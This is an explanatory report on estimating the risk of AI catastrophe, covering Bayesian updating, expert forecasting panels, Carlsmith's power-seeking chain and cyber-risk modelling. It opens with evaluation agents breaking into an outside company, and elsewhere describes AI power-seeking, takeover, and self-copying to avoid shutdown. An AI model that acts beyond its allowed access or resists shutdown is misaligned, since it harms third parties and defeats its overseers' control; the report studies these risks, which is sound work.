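In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but several accounts of how an AI catastrophe could happen involve agents acting outside the limits their developers set, so it should affect the weights given to those accounts.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds of model B against model A change by the ratio

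P(incident given B) / P(incident given A).

The starting weights are, as usual, 0.7 on A (0.1% risk per decade) and 0.3 on B (10%), which give a mean risk of 3.07% per decade. The table shows three invented sets of predictions for an incident of this general kind during 2026.

| Probability under A | Probability under B | New weight of B | New mean risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.63 | 6.4% |
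| 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 3.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.10 | 1.1% |

In the first row, the original odds of 0.3 to 0.7 become 0.3 × 0.20 to 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.060 to 0.035, which gives B a weight of 0.63. These predictions would suit someone who assumes in model A that developers keep control of their agents and in model B that this control weakens as the agents improve, and the incident doubles that person's estimate of the risk.

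The second row suits someone who expected trouble either way, perhaps because an evaluation of hacking skills encourages agents to hack. The third suits someone who would find a conspicuous break-in mildly reassuring. Some people think that AI systems in the safer world misbehave early and visibly, so that developers can correct them, while systems in the more dangerous world behave well until they are powerful enough to succeed.

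All three people have seen the same incident and made no mistake in the arithmetic. More facts about the break-in, such as what the agents were trying to achieve, would reduce their disagreement only if their models made different predictions about those facts.

Choosing the probabilities after an incident is risky, because people can easily misremember having expected it. A break-in at this company in this particular month was very unlikely under any model, so the analyst has to choose a broader class of incidents. The analyst then has to count everything in that class, including periods when nothing happened, because updating only on alarming news would lead to overestimating the danger. Someone who used the first row for 2026 should use it again if 2027 passes without a similar incident, which would lower B's weight from 0.63 to 0.59.

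A second break-in should change the weights very little if it came from the same flaw in the same company's agents as the first, because once the first had happened, the second was likely under either model. Counting it as new evidence of the same strength would instead raise B's weight from 0.63 to 0.87. The developer may also have fixed the flaw, in which case the updated weights partly describe a danger that no longer exists.

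The rule cannot detect that the list of models is incomplete. If the chance of such an incident were 1 in 1,000 under both model A and model B, the ratio would be 1 and the weights would not change, even though the incident had surprised everyone. Like the 55 heads, the incident would be a reason to suspect that the right model is missing. The rule cannot shift weight to a residual scenario, because nobody has said how likely the incident would be under it, so the panel would have to look for new branches.

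A panel can avoid much of the argument by writing down possible incidents at the start of each year, with the probability of each under every scenario. It can leave out incidents that are about equally likely under all the scenarios, since these would barely change the weights whether or not they happened.

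## Expert panels on the probability of AI catastrophe

The simplest way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to ask a panel for the probability of the whole event, without first building a logic tree. Organisers have done this with several panels in recent years. The panels' typical answers range from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4, partly because the organisers asked different kinds of people about different outcomes.

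### An early survey of five scenarios

One early survey asked how the risk divides among rival scenarios, but not how large it is. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that humanity had died out or permanently lost most of its future. They then gave probabilities to five accounts of how it had happened:

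- A single hostile AI system quickly became powerful enough to take over the world.
- Developers accidentally trained many AI systems to seek influence, and people later lost control of them.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of the ones people cared about.
- Developments in AI led to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Somebody deliberately misused AI.

A sixth option covered all other scenarios. On average, respondents gave each of the five scenarios 15 to 18% and the sixth option 25%. The averages for the five scenarios are close to the 16.7% that an equal split among six options would give, but this is because strong opinions cancelled out, not because respondents had no idea and divided the total evenly. Individually, 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more.

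Respondents had little confidence in those opinions. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about the odds on a fair die.

The median weight on "other scenarios" was 20%, higher than for any named scenario. Unlike the people who saw the pruned car diagrams, these respondents did not neglect the unlisted possibilities, perhaps because many already had one in mind. Most of the unlisted scenarios they described had never been made public. The organisers later acknowledged that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, so the weights do not divide the total probability into separate shares.

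The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and its respondents worked in a small field where most of the scenarios were only a few years old. Adding its medians across scenarios can also mislead. The median weight on each of the three scenarios about uncontrolled AI systems was at most 12.5%, so the medians sum to at most 37.5%, but the median of respondents' own totals for the three was 50%.

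### The tournament and the two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has asked several times how large the risk is. Its first large exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The 169 participants included 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

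The participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%, according to the online Longterm Wiki's summary of the Institute's work. In a separate survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the median machine-learning researcher gave extinction a probability of 5 to 10%.

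Debate did little to close the gap, so in April and May 2023 the Institute ran a smaller study about AI alone, which Rosenberg (2025) reports in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The concerned experts had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other members of the effective altruism movement. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, an average of the two groups' views would not show what experts in general believe.

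The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of economic output a year. An AI takeover that left a large population and a working economy would not count, even though many people would call it a catastrophe.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each group could summarise the other's case well, so a failure to listen is not a good explanation for the remaining disagreement.

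The two groups also agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to far exceed human abilities in every relevant field, and they thought AI systems would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and they had more faith in society's response.

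Some of the gap comes from the deadline and the strict definition. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system could, for example, copy itself and avoid shutdown. They could expect the answer to narrow a typical 22.7-point gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant by only about 1.2 points.

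Evidence can even drive the groups further apart. Suppose a concerned person expects such a finding with a probability of 80%, and would put the risk at 30% if it happened and 5% if it did not, so their present estimate is 25%. A sceptic expects the finding with a probability of 20%, and would put the risk at 0.4% if it happened and 0.025% if it did not, so their present estimate is 0.1%. The gap shrinks from about 25 percentage points to 5 if testers do not find the ability, but grows to almost 30 if they do, even though the sceptic's estimate quadruples.

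The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to general views about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the results suggested that this preference might result from their position rather than cause it, since anyone predicting something unprecedented has to argue from theory, while a sceptic can point to the record.

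### Whether sceptics know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) proposes that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research on it. Field invited 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 took part. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that its users can control and the other expecting future systems to act like agents with drives of their own.

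Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with it agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

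These correlations do not show that learning the terms makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. About 9% of the sample, or ten people, were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, so they alone could account for much of the correlation.

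Field also ran a better test by giving each participant one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but only 87 people finished this part, so the change could have been due to chance. A few minutes of reading is also a weak treatment. The sceptics in the Institute's debate spent a median of 80 hours on it and barely changed their views. Unfamiliarity may explain why some engineers dismiss the subject, but it probably explains little of the disagreement among people who have studied it.

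Some of the apparent disagreement may also be about words. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is 2% but keeps hearing estimates of 20% could sincerely agree with both.

### The 2026 panel

The Institute now runs a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts, from industry, academia and other fields, answer new questions about AI every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

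In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for such a catastrophe due to AI, at different levels of AI progress by 2030. Slow progress means that AI is by then a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

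| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median risk under rapid progress is about 12 times as high as under slow progress for 2030, and 5 times as high for the later dates. The ratio may fall because the two cases differ only in what happens up to 2030. Even if AI advances slowly until then, people could still build very powerful systems by 2060, which would also explain why the risk under slow progress rises 25-fold between 2030 and 2100.

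In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protections.

The experts did expect smaller disasters. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62%. The public gave 35%. The superforecasters gave a slightly higher figure than the experts, 70%, although their 2022 median for extinction had been about an eighth of the AI experts', so a group's forecast for one level of harm is a poor guide to its forecast for another.

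The panel also estimated the risk of equally deadly catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. The wording therefore allows experts who expect the same events to give different answers. If AI systems help to plan a war, one expert may count the deaths as AI-related and another may not.

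### The panel's answers as a small logic tree

A logic tree could naturally branch first on the pace of AI progress, with the risks in the table at the ends of its branches. Two surveys provide a probability for each pace. Respondents to both were asked which of three descriptions of AI in 2030 (slow, moderate or rapid progress) would fit best.

In the standing panel's first survey, in summer 2025, experts gave average weights of 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025). That leaves 49% for moderate progress. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' average weights were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid.

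The Institute's summary gives no median risk for moderate progress, which has the largest weight in both sets. If that risk, m, lies somewhere between the slow and rapid figures, the tree can still give a range. For 2100, the first set of weights gives

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10% = 2.9% + 0.49m.

This is 3.8% if m is 2% and 7.8% if m is 10%. The same calculation for the other dates and weights gives the following results.

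| Catastrophe by the end of | With the AI panel's weights | With the economists' weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% to 0.7% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| 2050 | 1.9% to 3.9% | 1.6% to 3.5% |
| 2100 | 3.8% to 7.8% | 3.1% to 6.9% |

For 2100, switching between the two sets of weights changes the result by less than one percentage point, while the missing figure for moderate progress could change it by about four. The most useful extra question for this tree would therefore be about the risk under moderate progress, which each expert could answer in a few minutes.

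The ranges in the table cover only that missing figure. A larger problem is that the tree combines medians. Suppose three experts each think slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and give these risks.

| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Second | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Third | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 1.3% | 17.3% | 9.3% |

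The median risks are 2% and 10%, the same as the real panel's for 2100. A tree built from them gives 6%, whereas the experts' overall estimates have a median of 5% and a mean of 9.3%. The third expert accounts for most of the mean but could have said 90% for rapid progress without changing any of the medians. If the real panel has a minority as worried as the concerned group of 2023, a tree built from medians would not show it. The tree also cannot show whether the experts who expect rapid progress are the ones who think it most dangerous, a pattern that would raise the mean further. The Institute could avoid both problems by calculating each expert's overall estimate from that person's own answers and publishing the mean and the spread.

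The experts had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, so the 23% for rapid progress may not be a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it if it did not. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%, more than twice the expert's probability. After Bouchard and another critic objected, the Institute corrected its report, which had presented the shares as probabilities. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question because the organisers can check the answer and so reward accuracy. That is an advantage, but a logic tree needs probabilities, and the organisers could have asked for those as well.

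Bouchard also objects that even the "slow" description is ambitious, since it includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard adds that making it the lowest option may have raised people's expectations. Murphy replies that respondents had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level.

By 2026 the error could easily have been in the other direction. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040, experts and superforecasters both gave higher answers (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Karger and colleagues report that the standing panel gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026 than their own respondents did. Moving ten percentage points of weight from slow to rapid progress would add 0.8 percentage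 points to the estimate for 2100, so out-of-date weights matter less here than the use of medians.

Wording can have a much larger effect when probabilities are small. Bouchard cites a survey, published by the Institute in 2023, that asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. People with forecasting experience are probably less suggestible, but the gap between the two formats is thousands of times larger than the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. A panel asked about very low risks should therefore answer in both formats and explain any conflict between them.

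### Whether track records can set the weights

Because these estimates differ so much, it would help to know which forecasters deserve more trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The AI questions among them were about scores on three tests of language models and when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022 to the actual outcomes.

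| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If each group were a single forecaster and the four outcomes were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in favour of the experts by the four ratios, giving about 65 to 1. But the four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so someone who missed that would have been wrong on all four. Treating them as one outcome and averaging each group's probabilities gives odds of about 2.5 to 1.

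The difference between 2.5 and 65 does not matter very much for the combined estimate. Weighting the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% equally gives an average extinction risk of 1.7%. Odds of 2.5 to 1 in favor of the AI experts raise it to 2.3%, and odds of 65 to 1 raise it to just under 3%. No weights could raise it above 3%, because a weighted average of two figures cannot exceed the larger one.

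Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where the experts' forecasts were less accurate. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. People who generally expect fast technological change will do well on questions about fields where it happens, so the AI results alone may exaggerate the experts' skill.

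The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held particular views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so giving these forecasters more weight would leave the average estimate of extinction risk roughly unchanged. Skill at short-term forecasting may still help with longer-term questions. The most accurate quarter of participants might all have been better judges of extinction risk and still have disagreed with each other, but their record would then be no reason to prefer one side of that disagreement.

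The short-term questions were also a poor test of judgment about catastrophes. Individual forecasters did no better than rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change rule would also score perfectly on extinction every year until extinction occurred. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so pooling forecasts was more useful than trying to identify the best forecasters.

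The tournament also tried to measure skill by asking participants to predict each other's forecasts, which organisers can score without waiting until 2100. According to the Longterm Wiki, those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

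The 2022 finding that superforecasters were too cautious about AI may already be out of date as a guide to which group underestimates it. In spring 2026, the standing panel predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. An analyst who discounted superforecasters because of the 2022 results would now be discounting the group that expects faster progress. The panel's experts also expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage 3.4-hour tasks at the same success rate, and an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

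Performance weighting is possible for the first fork of the tree, the pace of progress. Questions about next year's test results are similar to questions about AI in 2030, the answers arrive quickly, and the standing panel is collecting enough of them for a method such as Cooke's. There are no suitable seed questions for the risk that follows from each pace, because nobody has seen what happens to a society with AI that surpasses the best humans. Most of the disagreement is probably about this risk. The sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 gave nearly the same chance of very capable AI by 2100 but differed more than a hundredfold on the risk. Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern among economists, whose disagreement about growth in 2030 came almost entirely from what they expected AI to do to the economy at a given pace.

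An analyst could therefore use performance weights for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and equal weights for the risk under each. The overall estimate would then reflect new evidence about AI's abilities, but it would still depend mostly on the experts' untested opinions.

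## Estimates of AI catastrophe built from separate steps

Instead of asking experts how likely a whole catastrophe is, an analyst can describe one route to it, split the route into steps, and ask how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The formula holds whether or not the steps are independent. The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, however, and the result covers only the route to catastrophe that the analyst described.

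### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that advanced AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The estimate covers systems that make plans, understand how power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking.

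| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
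| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith did not claim much precision. Using low and high figures for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. If the first two steps are now regarded as settled, the other four multiply to 9.9%.

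Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own figures. Their overall estimates ranged from about 1 in 5 million to more than 77%. Two reviewers gave the same overall estimate, 2%, which hid their disagreement about the steps. One gave the first step 10% and the fourth 95%, while the other gave them 90% and 10%. If someone built such a system tomorrow, the first step would be certain, so the first reviewer's estimate should rise about tenfold and the second's by only about a tenth.

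### Whether long chains push the estimate down

A common objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The estimate could end up too low in two ways.

People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not would have to give six steps an average probability of 89%. If the person cautiously lowers every step by five percentage points, the result falls from 50% to 35%. With twelve steps, it falls to 26%, even though the person's underlying belief is the same.

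People may also fail to imagine how much they would have learned from the earlier steps. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the dangerous one, each of six steps has a probability of 0.9, and in the safe one, each has a probability of 0.3. Before any step has happened, each has an overall probability of 0.6, and 0.6⁶ is 4.7%. But if the first step happens, the dangerous world becomes more likely, so the second step should get 0.75. The remaining steps should get 0.84, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, and the correct product is 27%. An expert who answers 0.6 each time underestimates the risk almost sixfold, even though each answer is reasonable on its own.

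Carlsmith acknowledges both problems but replies that a short chain can mislead too, because some outcomes need many conditions, which it may hide. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence, since Carlsmith already knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent.

The three-step version is more useful for comparing people's estimates. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Because both estimates use the same steps, the length of the chain can't explain the difference between 5% and 77%. The largest part of the difference comes from the last step, whether the misaligned systems that people deploy would go on to disempower humanity. The two estimates for that step differ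 by a factor of almost five.

Asking people for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step shows whether their answers are consistent. One of Carlsmith's reviewers gave six figures that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%, partly out of concern about the multiple-stage fallacy. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put both kinds of question to 42 people from online communities interested in the subject. Their average answers for the steps multiplied to 18.7%, somewhat below the 23.2% average of their direct estimates. Part of that gap may come from multiplying averages, which ignores any tendency for the same people to give high probabilities at every step.

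### Routes that the chain leaves out

The same catastrophe can happen even if one of the steps is false. For example, a laboratory might build a power-seeking system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats the 5% as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking systems that do not fit the six steps. The adjusted figure still leaves out catastrophes caused by people misusing AI or by misaligned systems that do not seek power.

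An analyst can instead ask what has to happen for humanity to survive. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith's framing focuses on avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely, which may lower everyone's estimates. Soares similarly thinks that several things must all go right.

Caution about assigning high probabilities raises the estimated chance of catastrophe when the steps are successes needed for survival, and lowers it when they are failures needed for catastrophe. For example, a cautious person might give each of six steps a probability of 80%. If survival needs all six successes, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. If catastrophe needs all six failures, the chance of catastrophe is 26%.

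*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, lists four ways for humanity to survive. Scientific obstacles may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance, the risk is about 66%.

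An overlooked route to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's estimate too low, while an overlooked way to survive makes this estimate too high. Adding a fifth survival story with a 30% chance of working would lower the 66% to 46%. The two lists are therefore a useful check on each other, and an analyst who gets different answers from them should look for what each one leaves out.

### When each step is a range

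Nobody knows the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps to the nearest percentage point, so replacing each figure with a range seems natural. Bates did this with the survey answers. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each of the six questions separately, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean, 1.6%, which is less than a tenth of the 18.7% from multiplying the averages. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

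A smaller example shows where the low figure comes from. Suppose an analyst thinks that each of two steps has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and finds the two values equally credible. The four combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Most of these results are low because the product is high only when both values are high. The median and the geometric mean are both 9%. The mean is 25%, the same as the product of the two average probabilities, 0.5 × 0.5. Using ranges instead of the averages does not change the mean if the ranges are independent.

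*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) found the same pattern in Carlsmith's chain. When the modellers widened the ranges around his six figures, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean fell very slightly, because they had kept each step's median fixed instead of its mean.

They also pointed out that the effect reverses if the steps are successes that survival requires. In the small example with two such steps, the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median chance of catastrophe is 91% and the mean is 75%. If wider ranges justified optimism about the first chain, they would have to justify pessimism about the second, and ignorance cannot be evidence for both. A person deciding what to do about a yes-or-no event needs the mean probability.

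Bates took the method from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. It works there because the paradox is about the chance that there are no such civilisations, and a wide range for their number can have a high mean and still leave that chance large. For AI, the low results do not show how likely the catastrophe is, but they do show that research could change the estimate a great deal. Bates's advice to find out which kind of world we live in is sound.

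Drawing each step's answer from a different person creates a separate problem. The computer may combine an optimist's first answer with a pessimist's fifth, producing an estimate that nobody gave. Bates concedes that the method is very sensitive to correlations between the steps, and the reviews of Carlsmith's report show how large the effect can be. Nine reviewers gave a figure for each of the six steps. Multiplying each reviewer's own figures and averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. Averaging the reviewers' answers to each step and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, which is also the mean that random mixing would produce. Random mixing therefore halves the average estimate, because reviewers who were worried about one step tended to be worried about the others.

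The geometric mean of the nine results is 1.2%, or 4.7% without the reviewer who estimated 1 in 5 million. Readers of the essay's forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, debated whether a geometric mean was right, and one defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default for combining equally credible forecasters. This is the earlier dispute about pooling, which concerns disagreement between people, so it gives no reason for one person who is unsure about every step to expect a safer world.

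### Giving weight to rival views

Although a chain gives one account of how the catastrophe happens, the probability of a step can come from several rival accounts. For example, Carlsmith's 65% for the first step drew partly on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy, where Ajeya Cotra had in 2020 weighted six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy.

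| Hypothesis about the computation needed | Cotra's weight in 2020 |
|---|---|
| About as much as a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Enough to train a neural network on short tasks | 20% |
| The same, on medium-length tasks | 30% |
| The same, on long tasks | 15% |
| An amount inferred from the size of the human genome | 10% |
| As much as all of evolution | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, leaving 10% for the possibility that none of the six was enough. The weights, combined with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, gave a median date of around 2050. Two years later Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because training on short tasks now seemed more likely to be enough. The tree already had a branch for that possibility, so Cotra could give it more weight without rebuilding the model. Carlsmith's later steps have no such branches, so a reader who disagrees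 with the 40% for step five can only replace it with another number.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy used a fault tree to locate the disagreement between Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took the danger very seriously, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who thought Bostrom exaggerated it. They then showed how an analyst could weight the two experts' views. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, it is usually better to average the experts' complete estimates than their answers to each step, because an expert who is right about one step is more likely to be right about the next.

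The 2023 model belongs to a larger project, Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), which aims to treat conflicting models of AI risk as competing experts. So far it contains only one detailed model, Carlsmith's, so the modellers weigh it against general arguments about how far to trust any such model. These include the argument that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one, which raises the estimate, and the poor record of past predictions of doom and of transformative technology, which lowers it. The user chooses how much weight to give Carlsmith's model and how much to give the general arguments. If Carlsmith's model gives 5% and the general arguments suggest 1%, a weighting of three to one in the model's favour gives 4% and equal weighting gives 3%. People at a workshop on the model recommended equal weighting.

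These general arguments are easy to count twice. Carlsmith tried to allow for the fact that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, so the 5% already includes part of that doubt. An analyst who wants to apply an outside weight should first ask the expert for figures without any such allowance.

### A method that starts from recorded harm

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin with harms that already happen without AI and estimate how much AI adds to them. They developed their six-step method on cyberattacks.

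1. Choose a few representative scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a chain of the tactics an attacker needs.
3. Estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
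4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a hacking test.
5. Ask experts how a system with a given score would change each quantity. The experts follow the IDEA protocol and give a best estimate with a range.
6. Combine the estimates by random sampling.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. With a certain AI model, the experts expect 60 groups to make 6 attempts each, with an 8% success rate and damage of $2.5 million per success. The expected damage is then $72 million a year, 3.6 times as much, although no single quantity has risen by more than 60%. A developer who tested only one skill could miss this effect.

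A companion study applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its models link quantities in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. One piece of evidence, such as a higher test score, can then change the estimates for several steps at once. Touzet and colleagues find that most published attempts to quantify AI risk pay too little attention to how the steps depend on each other, a weakness that the network addresses.

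Only part of such a model rests on recorded frequencies. Police reports, insurance claims and security firms' records give some idea of how many groups attack, how often they succeed and what the attacks cost, although victims do not report everything. Test scores are also measurements, but they measure the AI system rather than the harm. Experts have to judge how a given score would affect real attackers. Because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of crime, Murray and colleagues also try using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. The forecasts can at least be corrected, because if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, analysts know that something is wrong with it.

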